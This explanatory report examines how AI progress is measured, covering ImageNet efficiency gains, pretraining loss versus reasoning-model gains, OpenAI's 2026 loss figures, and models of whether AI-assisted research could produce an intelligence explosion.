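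The researchers left AlexNet on its original training schedule, however, so some of the apparent advantage of later designs must come from the difference in schedules. If that difference accounts for a factor of two to four in the second ShuffleNet's 25-fold improvement, the rest of the improvement is a factor of about 6 to 12. AlexNet's long training run also inflates the comparison. AlexNet was within half a point of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if training had stopped there, EfficientNet's advantage would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Other choices made the newer networks' advantage look smaller. The researchers' copy of AlexNet began from better starting weights than the original, and they did little to tune the newer networks to reach a low accuracy target quickly.

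The contest's second task, object detection, allows a similar test for data. In this task, a program must find every object in a picture and draw a box around it. The University of Amsterdam's 2013 system scored 22.6%, and 26.3% after its developers retrained it on the larger 2014 collection. Their new system scored 32.0% on the same collection. Of the 9.4 points gained between the two years, 3.7 came from the data and 5.7 from the method.

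### A forecast of unsustainable cost

Thompson and colleagues expected this kind of progress to become too expensive to sustain. They collected 1,058 research papers and compared the error of published image classifiers with the compute used to train them. Compute had grown with roughly the ninth power of performance, so halving the error took about 2^9, or 512, times as much. Expressed as a scaling law like those for language models, this is an exponent of about 0.11, within the range that researchers have found for text.

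A follow-up article, *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2021), projected that if recent gains continued, the best systems would reach an error of 5% by 2025. This must mean top-1 error, since the record top-5 error had already fallen below 5% in 2015. Training such a system would take 10^28 operations, cost $100 billion and release as much carbon dioxide as New York City does in a month. Thompson and colleagues presented this projection as a reason why researchers would have to find much more efficient methods or accept slower progress, and didn't expect anyone to pay that much.

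Such a forecast is extremely sensitive to the exponent. Noisy Student, a leading system in 2020, had a top-1 error of about 11.6%. Under the ninth-power rule, reaching 5% would take (11.6/5)^9, or about 2,000, times as much compute. Thompson and colleagues also estimated the exponent from the hardware that developers used and got about 14, which gives a factor of 130,000, close to the 100,000 in their 2020 paper. In the ninth-power estimate, compute explained only 43% of the variation between models, partly because the models differed in many other ways. A critic in the forum thread *Preprint The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* faulted the paper's first version for neglecting earlier scaling studies, in which the same design was trained at many sizes.

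Better methods would also have reduced the compute required. If they halved it every nine months, as Erdil and Besiroglu estimate, five years of progress would have cut a 100,000-fold increase to about 1,000-fold, which is still large for an image classifier.

The error did not fall as fast as the extrapolation implied. ViT-e brought it to about 9% in 2022, when a steady decline from 11.6% to 5% would have reached about 8.3%. The best-known later models stayed close to 9%. Nobody spent anything like $100 billion on the problem, so the forecast was right that the old trend would not continue. But cost is only one possible reason, because the test itself was becoming unreliable by then.

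### Label errors and harder tests

Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of the contest's test photographs and found five wrong labels, or 0.3%. That hardly mattered when the best error was 28%, but it is more than a tenth of SENet's 2.25%. In 2021, Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller reported a larger problem that this check had missed. They estimated that at least 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use for most top-1 results, are faulty, counting photographs that fit more than one label. A program that identified every object correctly would still be marked wrong on many of these photographs, so it might have to reproduce the labellers' habits to reach an error of 5%.

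High scores also depended on the kind of photographs in the collection. Thompson and colleagues cite one experiment in which accuracy dropped by 11% to 14% on new photographs chosen to resemble the old ones, and another in which it dropped by about 45% when objects appeared in unusual positions. A system with a high average score could also do badly on particular objects. The system in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* missed 49% of the letter openers.

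The organisers ended the contest in 2017 and, in ImageNet's *Beyond ILSVRC* (2017), announced a workshop on the field's unanswered questions. Researchers had already begun to turn to harder tasks with more room to improve. In object detection, the winning score rose from 23% in 2013 to 44%, 62%, 66% and then 73% in 2017, according to Park and colleagues. From 2015 to 2017, detection scores rose by 11 percentage points while the classification error fell by 1.3.

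Programs have matched people sooner on later tests. Hernandez and Brown note that this took 15 years on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, seven years on ImageNet and nine months on GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018. This doesn't by itself prove that progress accelerated, because the designers of each test chose how hard to make it relative to what existing systems could do.

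## Successive language models: a slowdown, a change of method and a new acceleration

Developers of language models got most of their early progress from pretraining larger networks on more text. By late 2024, this approach seemed to be producing smaller gains. Employees of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic told several publications that the companies' next models were falling short of expectations, according to the news article *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*. All three companies were shifting effort from pretraining to other techniques, such as fine-tuning and letting a model work through a problem in several steps.

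### From Orion to GPT-4.5

At first, outsiders could judge OpenAI's new model, code-named Orion, only by the fact that OpenAI had not released it. Anthropic had also held back its largest new model, Claude 3.5 Opus. The research firm SemiAnalysis thought this was because a large model could be used privately to improve smaller ones. The Understanding AI newsletter article *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* objected that a company could do that and also sell the large model. OpenAI had just introduced a $200-a-month subscription for the strongest version of its reasoning model o1, so it evidently believed that some customers would pay a lot for better answers. If Orion had been dramatically better than existing models, OpenAI would probably have sold it.

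OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's index, the ECI, gives these scores for OpenAI's models of the period:

| Model | Release | Type | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Ordinary | 126.2 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Ordinary | 128.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Reasoning | 142.7 |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | Reasoning | 141.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Ordinary | 137.6 |
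| o3 | April 2025 | Reasoning | 147.1 |

GPT-4.5 was a respectable successor to GPT-4o. It scored nearly nine points higher and was about two points above the trend for ordinary models. But o1, released ten weeks earlier, scored five points higher than GPT-4.5.

GPT-4.5 also took a lot of computation to train. A participant in the forum discussion *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* estimated that the run took about 3 × 10^26 operations if OpenAI used 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for three months at 40% of their theoretical speed. Outside estimates for GPT-4 are around 2 × 10^25, so GPT-4.5 may have used about fifteen times as many.

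The pretraining itself seems to have worked. OpenAI later published loss figures for its models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that GPT-4.5's loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5, which came out fourteen months later. Orion's problem was that OpenAI had meanwhile found a cheaper way to get better answers.

### Teaching existing models to reason

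The cheaper way was to train an existing pretrained model further by reinforcement learning. The developer gives the model problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, and has it write out its reasoning before each answer. If the model solves a problem in two of 16 attempts, the training algorithm makes the steps in those two attempts more probable and the steps in the other 14 less probable. Over many thousands of problems, the model learns habits that lead to right answers, such as checking its work and abandoning approaches that aren't working. DeepMind had done something similar with AlphaGo, which first imitated human players and then learned from wins and losses.

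OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 show how much this can add. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that their pretraining losses were about the same but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's figures in the table above show a slightly smaller gap of 18 points. Ordinary models had been gaining about 6 points a year, so they would have needed three years to gain that much, but o3 was released eleven months after GPT-4o.

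The Chinese developer DeepSeek provides a cleaner comparison, because it has disclosed that its ordinary model V3 and its reasoning model R1 started from the same pretrained base. V3 scored 133.1 on the ECI in December 2024. Less than four weeks later, R1 scored 139.7.

Pretraining loss doesn't reflect this kind of improvement. It measures how well a model predicts the next token of someone else's text when it can't reason first. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026), a short news summary, reports that OpenAI acknowledges that reasoning before an answer does not reduce the loss.

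Developers could also expand reinforcement learning very quickly at first, because it started as a small part of the training budget. A tenfold increase in a stage that takes 1% of the compute raises the total by only 9%. Once the stage takes half of the compute, it can't keep growing much faster than the whole budget.

Combining the two advances by teaching a model as large as GPT-4.5 to reason would have made sense, but the available hardware made this difficult. A reasoning model writes very long answers, and the chips that run it must hold all its parameters in fast memory. In *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead*, the same participant calculated that the best widely available Nvidia servers each had 1.5 terabytes of this memory, which was practical for models of one to three trillion parameters. Nvidia's next system, which was only starting to be used in large numbers, had 13.7 terabytes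 and could hold a model of seven trillion parameters in a single rack. This may partly explain why developers applied reinforcement learning to smaller models first and returned to larger ones later.

### A faster frontier after 2024

Epoch AI calculates from data up to August 2026 that the ECI frontier rose by about 6 points a year among ordinary models and by 14 a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At the moment of the change, the trend line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the line for ordinary models at 132.6. This 4.7-point gap was a modest jump, equal to about nine months of progress at the old pace. The change of pace mattered more, since it widened the gap to more than eight points within six months.

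Progress didn't keep accelerating after that. A straight line fits the record-setting reasoning models well from September 2024 to June 2026, so this period looks like a single change of pace with a small jump at the start.

A comparison over longer intervals can hide the change. Epoch AI found that METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, grew 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, compared with 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Given the release dates, it doubled every 6.2 months in the later interval and every 6.5 months in the earlier one. These rates are close because the later interval contains both the slow period before September 2024 and the fast one after it, which roughly cancel out.

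The acceleration also depends on the kind of task. In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI found it in three measures that rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. A fourth measure, based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not trained for. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration.

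In late 2026 models still did much better on checkable tasks than on other work. METR's November update included tasks that require judgment, such as designing a new test for AI models. METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with the length of task that models manage inside AI companies, both at an 80% success rate. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A faster rise in ECI scores therefore doesn't mean that models became useful for ordinary work at the same rate.

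Developers also accelerated at different times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI, whose models began improving faster and overtook the others. For a while, OpenAI's trend was therefore almost identical to the frontier's. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, but their pace of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025.

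Epoch AI's scores support the part about Anthropic. Anthropic's best score rose by 12.5 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, and by 21 points a year from then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Each company seems to have had one acceleration, and adding them together would wrongly suggest that the field had sped up fourfold.

nostalgebraist suspects that both accelerations had the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning, and that Anthropic adopted it later. Many people had instead attributed Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents helping with its research. Nobody had given that explanation for OpenAI's similar acceleration in 2024, when agents were much weaker. Anthropic did release a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as early as February 2025, so the argument requires that it scaled up the training only months afterwards.

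### Several releases from one base

Pretraining a new base model takes months, while another round of post-training is much quicker. Developers can therefore release several models from one base and improve the post-training each time. DeepSeek did this with V3 and R1, releasing an updated version of each in the spring of 2025. All four models share one base, and in order of release they scored 133.1, 139.7, 137.1 and 142.0.

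This practice makes the change from one base to the next look smaller than it is. Suppose four releases from base A score 100, 104, 107 and 109, and four from base B score 112, 116, 119 and 121. B is 12 points better than A at every stage of post-training. But users compare the first release from B with the last release from A, which has had the most post-training, so they see a gain of only 3 points.

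Outsiders infer that OpenAI and Anthropic also reuse a base model across releases, but neither company publishes a full list of which releases share a base. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had nearly the same loss. That is consistent with OpenAI reusing one base several times, but also with it training several bases of similar quality.

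For Anthropic, the evidence is a METR chart that includes some unreleased models under neutral labels. Two of them share dates with public models, and dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, infers that each pair consists of two versions of one pretrained model. The models in each pair differed by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at Anthropic's recent pace. If the inference is right, some points on such charts reflect further work on the same pretrained model, so closely spaced points are weaker evidence of a trend than the same number of separately pretrained models would be.

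### A forecast of two S-curves

If reasoning was a one-time addition to a stalled technology, progress should slow once developers have exhausted it. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, made this argument in February 2026. They used METR's time horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. METR had fitted an exponential to such data, with one doubling about every seven months. Ge and colleagues proposed a product of two parts:

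time horizon = c · base · (1 + k · reasoning)

Here c and k are constants, and "base" and "reasoning" each follow an S-curve over time. For ordinary models, the reasoning term is zero. The two parts multiply because reasoning makes a good base model more useful but can do little for a bad one.

A product of this kind can look exponential for a long time. In the invented example below, the multiplier stands for the whole expression in brackets:

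| Period | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, in minutes | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Reasoning multiplier | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 2 | 3.5 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| Time horizon, in minutes | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8.4 | 18 | 35 | 60 | 80 | 90 |

The time horizon roughly doubles in each of the first five periods, even though the base has nearly stopped improving by the fourth. Growth then fades because no third technology follows. Ge and colleagues prove more generally that, with any number of evenly spaced S-curves, growth continues until the last one levels off.

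An S-curve grows fastest at its inflection point. In the fit to METR's data, base models reached that point in November 2024 and reasoning was due to reach it in June 2026. The resulting forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then fell below it.

The fit is weak evidence for a plateau. Ge and colleagues compared curves by their squared error in the time horizon itself, whereas METR had fitted its logarithm. An error of ten minutes therefore counts the same for GPT-2, which could only do tasks lasting a few seconds, as for GPT-5, which could do tasks lasting more than two hours. As a result, the comparison depends almost entirely on the most recent models. Their formula also has more adjustable constants than METR's, and they tested it only on the data they had used to fit it. They acknowledge these problems and present a plateau as a plausible alternative, not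 as a refutation of METR.

They also fitted a single S-curve with an inflection point in June 2025, but later results contradict it. An S-curve is at half its maximum at the inflection point. METR's estimates from around that time were about an hour and a half for o3 and two and a quarter hours for GPT-5, which implies a maximum of roughly four hours. METR estimated 719 minutes, or about twelve hours, for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released four days before the date on the paper. METR had revised its set of tasks in the meantime, but that can hardly explain a threefold difference.

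The forecast with two S-curves is harder to test. It seemed to be coming true for a while in the summer of 2026. Claude Fable 5 set an ECI record of 162.5 on 9 June, and no model had beaten it by mid-August, when Epoch AI's trend line had reached 164.5. But in November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, above the trend of about 168 and at the top of Epoch AI's 90% range for the next record, which ran from about 165 to 174. METR's November update also found some capabilities still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America, although Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

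No plateau had appeared by November, but five months is a short test because an S-curve still rises steeply just after its inflection point. However, one of the forecast's premises had already failed. The forecast was based partly on the idea that base models had passed their period of fast improvement in 2024 and would need a breakthrough to resume it. OpenAI's figures suggest that in 2026 its base models began to improve faster than they had in years.

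### OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argued that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a large body of text, so developers should track how well their models predict it. Pachocki called this measure log-perplexity, which is another name for the loss.

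OpenAI measured all the models on the same held-out text from its private code, which it had relied on for testing since at least GPT-4.5. In remarks quoted on the notes page *GPT 4.5*, people who built that model called the company's codebase their best held-out test and joked that a model is its "monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code).

The middle column below gives approximate figures from OpenAI's post, as overfeed.news reports them. The last column converts each loss into the constant probability per token that would produce it.

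| Model or range | Loss | Equivalent probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

Small differences per token add up over a passage. A fall of 0.15 per token, from 0.91 to 0.76, comes to 15 over 100 tokens, so the better model gives a typical 100-token piece of code a probability e^15 (about three million) times as high.

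METR fitted two connected straight lines to the figures for the released models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the first pace and just under one at the second. OpenAI's chart also includes an unreleased model, which METR left out of the fit.

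The sevenfold increase is large partly because the earlier pace was so low. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as much as the first of METR's lines falls in more than three and a half years. It then barely moved from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, apart from a brief improvement with GPT-4.5. The line therefore covers an early drop and a long stall, neither of which looks much like steady progress at 0.022 a year. The pace of 2026 is much less unusual when compared with the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

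Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the chart as confirmation that pretraining had always remained worthwhile and had only become less exciting than reinforcement learning. That describes 2026 fairly, but it is less convincing for earlier years, because most of the improvement in OpenAI's released models between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 did not come from lower loss.

On 4 December Anthropic published its own loss curve. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws at OpenAI, set it beside OpenAI's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The loss falls over time in both. The levels of the two curves can't be compared directly, because a loss depends on the test text and on how a model's tokenizer divides it. Falling loss at both companies also doesn't establish that both sped up in 2026.

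### Delayed repairs and unused compute

The least dramatic explanation for the break is that OpenAI fixed a problem. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from around March 2026, very close to the break in METR's fit.

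On this account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied two years of accumulated improvements at once, and then used computing power it had acquired in the meantime but had been unable to use for pretraining. About five or six months separate Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders usually estimate that a developer's largest runs take three to four months, so there was enough time for one or more further increases in scale, especially if the runs overlapped. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but treats it as the default explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out.

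Rough arithmetic supports gw. In the *Meek Models* calculation, a leading developer's effective compute grows 14-fold a year, which removes about 34% of the reducible loss each year at the exponent of 0.155 used there. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the irreducible loss on its code. If it is 0.5, GPT-4's reducible loss was 0.41, and an ordinary year of growth would have cut it by about 0.14. The cut would have been about 0.20 if the irreducible loss is 0.3, and about 0.10 if it is 0.6. The 2026 pace of 0.156 a year is within that range, while the slow years' pace of 0.022 is far below it. The exponent comes from a different kind of text, so these estimates could be well off, but they suggest that the slow years need explaining at least as much as the fast one.

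If a backlog caused the break, the fast pace should end once OpenAI has used it up. The loss would then fall only as fast as new compute and new methods allow.

### Better data, better algorithms or help from AI

OpenAI may also have found better ways to pretrain a model. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested where such gains came from in the past. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model, and a public collection of training text. They trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10^19 operations. They compared the models on ten fairly easy tests instead of by their loss, because each collection of text would have favoured the models trained on it.

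At the largest budget, six years of better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and six years of better model designs and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so together they cut the compute needed by a factor of about 44, or 1.9 a year.

The early collection was small and crude, with about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. Later collections draw on the whole public internet, and their makers train separate programs to pick out the text that will help a model most.

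These results may not carry over to the largest models. A small model has limited capacity, so the quality of its training text matters a lot, whereas a large one can train on a lot of mediocre text without much harm. Strict filtering also leaves less text, and repeating the same text many times works worse than using a larger, lower-quality collection. Patel and Han add that better designs helped mainly by making it possible to train very large models at all, rather than by improving efficiency. Many of them prevented training runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Experiments with small models can't measure that benefit. This kind of progress could also produce a sudden improvement in loss, since a developer who removes such an obstacle can immediately use much more compute.

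Of the possible explanations for the break in 2026, AI assistance would have the largest consequences, because it could keep raising the pace. In November 2026 METR reported that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America. But the break also fits a known repair and a known stock of chips, so it isn't strong evidence that AI contributed. Lorica and overfeed.news report that Pachocki thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. He would have less reason to put this in the future if such advances had already caused the break.

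These explanations are compatible, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. If the recent models lay on an extension of the old curve, more compute would explain the improvement. If they lay below it, OpenAI must have found better data or methods.

### A test made of code

The choice of test could explain part of the break. OpenAI's test consists entirely of code, and developers can change the share of code in the training data, which Raschka gives as an example of the unglamorous work that improves pretraining. If OpenAI increased that share in 2026, the loss on its codebase would fall faster than the loss on novels or legal documents, and the chart would overstate the general improvement.

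A change of tokenizer can have a large effect on the reported loss, because the loss is an average per token. Suppose GPT-4's tokenizer splits a file into 300 tokens and the model's total loss is 273, or 0.91 per token. A newer tokenizer splits the same file into 285 longer tokens. A model that uses it and predicts the file equally well still has a total loss of 273, but its loss per token is 0.96. It therefore appears worse than GPT-4 by more than two years of progress at the old pace.

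OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. If it doesn't, some of the apparent stall after GPT-4 could be an artefact of the change. This would not explain the acceleration in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the whole curve may be an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that this explains the break. A small test set makes each measurement noisier, but all the models are tested on the same text, so most of the noise should affect them in the same way. It would be more informative to repeat the measurement on several kinds of private text, using loss per character, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

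### Why the indexes did not break with the loss

The ECI and METR's own capability index, the MCI, do not show the sharp break that appears in OpenAI's loss. According to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), the METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested on 5 December that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

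An invented example shows how this could hide an improvement in pretraining. An older model scores 40% on a test with short answers and gains 15 points for each tenfold increase in answer length. A newer model with a lower loss scores 50% with short answers but gains only 10 points for each tenfold increase. If both write answers a hundred times as long, both score 70%, so the benchmark shows no progress even though the newer model has a better base. To check the hypothesis, researchers could test many models at several fixed answer lengths.

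Past models with similar losses have had very different ECI scores. GPT-4.5 scores 137.6 and GPT-5.5 scores 158.7, while GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are 27 points apart. Reinforcement learning kept OpenAI's ECI scores rising while loss barely changed. The index could have kept rising at a similar pace in 2026 if better pretraining made up for shrinking gains from reinforcement learning.

The two measures also have different units, so a bend in one does not necessarily produce a bend of the same size in the other. The indexes may also just be lagging, since a new base model reaches its best scores after several rounds of post-training. Claude Fable 5.2's result in November was already at the top of the range the old trend predicted.

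The gap between loss and capability matters for a proposal Pachocki made along with the figures. He suggested that developers agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but noted that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Under a limit on loss alone, developers would have a reason to push reinforcement learning harder, despite its safety problems, and could use the waiting time to find better training methods. OpenAI could have gone from GPT-4o to o3 without getting closer to such a limit.

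## When AI systems help to build their successors

People designed AlexNet, AlphaGo and GPT-4, wrote their training code and decided what to change in the next version. AI now does part of this work. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers on average ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Researchers use the term recursive self-improvement for an AI designing and developing its own successor without human help. Anthropic has not reached that point and does not consider it inevitable.

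An AI system that helps to build its successor would create a feedback loop. A better model does more research, which produces a better successor, which does even more research. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is stronger.

AlphaGo Zero had a simpler feedback loop, in which its games became better training data as it improved. But DeepMind had fixed the network design and learning algorithm in advance, and AlphaGo Zero's progress slowed. An AI that does research could also change the design and the algorithm.

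### Fizzle or explode

In the 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that a loop of this kind was unlikely to produce steady progress, because that would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. If each gain led to too little further gain, the process would die out, and if it led to more, the process would explode. He thought past growth was a poor guide to a system that improves its own ability to make improvements, because human brains had stayed about the same while people improved their technology.

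Hanson replied by describing an imaginary company called UberTool, which uses its own tools to make better tools. Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, had tried something similar in the 1960s. His team built software to help them build better software and anticipated much of modern office computing, but they did not outgrow the rest of the industry. In Hanson's view, a better tool helps with only some of the work that goes into the next one, and a single group rarely makes enough of the improvements to get ahead of everyone else.

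The computer scientist Toby Walsh pointed out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2017) that an AI can keep improving itself forever and still gain very little overall. If an AI starts with a score of 100, gains 50 points in the first generation, and then gains half as much in each generation as in the one before, its scores are 150, 175, 187.5 and so on, and it never reaches 200. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad added that ideas get harder to find in most fields, that one slow step can hold up a whole process, and that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, as in chess.

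These replies show that an explosion isn't inevitable, but they don't rule one out. Walsh's halving is an assumption, and the chess example depends on measuring progress in Elo points. The relevant measure for the feedback loop is how much more research the better system can do.

### A model of the loop

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the loop with an AI that can do every part of AI research and runs on a fixed number of chips. At first the chips can run one copy, which writes one research paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two copies.

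Suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last. The next doubling needs 6 papers, which take two copies 3 months, and the one after that needs 18, which take four copies 4.5 months, so progress slows down. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the next two need 3 and 4.5 papers and take 1.5 and about 1.1 months, so progress speeds up even though ideas are still getting harder to find.

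The returns parameter *r* summarises how quickly ideas get harder to find. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, so efficiency is proportional to effort to the power *r*. To double efficiency, cumulative effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), which means that each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. Twice as many copies are available to do it. Therefore

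time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last doubling = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 0.8, then 1/r is 1.25, and each doubling takes 2^0.25 or 1.19 times as long as the last, an increase of 19%. If r is 1.4, then 1/r is about 0.714, and each doubling takes 2^(−0.286) or 0.82 times as long, a decrease of 18%. With a first doubling of 30 days, the times in days are:

| Doubling | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.4 |
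|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Second | 36 | 30 | 25 |
| Third | 42 | 30 | 20 |
| Fifth | 60 | 30 | 14 |
| Tenth | 143 | 30 | 5 |
| First ten together | 738 | 300 | 144 |

In the last column, the times shrink by a constant factor, so infinitely many of them add up to a finite total of 30 / (1 − 0.82), or about 167 days. According to the formula, efficiency would grow about a thousandfold by day 144 and become infinite at about day 167.

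Software progress can't keep accelerating forever, because a fixed set of chips performs a limited number of operations per second and any task needs some minimum number of operations. As software approaches that limit, r has to fall, and once it is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. Nobody knows how far away the limit is. Forethought doubts that the first AI able to do all AI research will already be close to it, because training that AI will probably have taken far more computation than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests that much more efficient learning is possible.

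In this model, Yudkowsky was right that steady growth requires an exact balance, since r must be exactly 1. But growth could look steady for a long time if r is close to 1. If r is 1.05, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the last, and efficiency must double 21 times, or grow two-million-fold, before the pace of progress doubles. People could also keep growth steady on purpose. Forethought suggests they might restrict AI when progress seemed too fast and relax the restrictions when it seemed too slow, much as governments did with lockdowns during the COVID pandemic.

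"Fizzle" is also a misleading word for the case where r is below 1. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, efficiency still grows about thirtyfold in the first ten months, which is a lot of progress to absorb even if the following years are slower.

### Estimates from chess and image recognition

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the work, by comparing past progress with the human effort behind it. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, review ways to do this. They start from a formula by the economist Charles Jones:

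growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

Here A is efficiency, I is current research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent β describes how much harder improvements become as A rises. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort speeds up research at any one time, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The returns parameter r is λ/β. If AI does the research and effort grows in proportion to A, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β), which rises over time only if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is greater than 1. The formula for doubling times above assumes that λ is 1. A lower λ with the same r would make successive doubling times more similar in length, but would not turn a slowdown into a speed-up.

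The quickest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In the United States economy from 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, so r was about 0.27. If AI research were like research in general, the loop would slow down quickly.

Software seems to give better returns. Erdil and colleagues estimate r at about 0.83 for computer chess, based on the efficiency of Stockfish from 2013 to 2024. For image recognition, Forethought reports a central estimate of 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.82 to 2.42. At the bottom of that range, each doubling would take 16% longer than the last, and at the top it would take 33% less time. We therefore can't tell from these data whether progress in image recognition would have exploded or slowed if the classifiers had been able to do the research themselves.

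One reason for the uncertainty is that nobody knows whose effort to count. In chess, the count could include only the developers of the leading programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. A small group usually grows faster in percentage terms, which makes r look lower. Stockfish's largest gain in efficiency came in 2020 from a type of neural network that shogi programmers had invented, and a count of Stockfish's own developers would miss their work. Erdil and colleagues found that in practice no measure of effort may fit the data significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect.

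Forethought draws on the same group's estimates for other kinds of software: 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how efficiently reinforcement learning uses experience, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. It gives the most weight to image recognition because that field is closest to today's AI. It then raises the estimate by perhaps a factor of two for methods that multiply the benefits of better training, such as fine-tuning and faster ways of running a model. It adds perhaps another factor of two for new abilities that efficiency figures don't measure. The resulting range is about 1 to 4. The adjustments are reasonable in direction, but they are judgments rather than measurements, and much of Forethought's case that r is above 1 depends on them.

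### Research with a fixed number of chips

Past researchers also had more computing power every year to test their ideas. If the added computing power caused much of the progress, an estimate of r that counts only people is too high.

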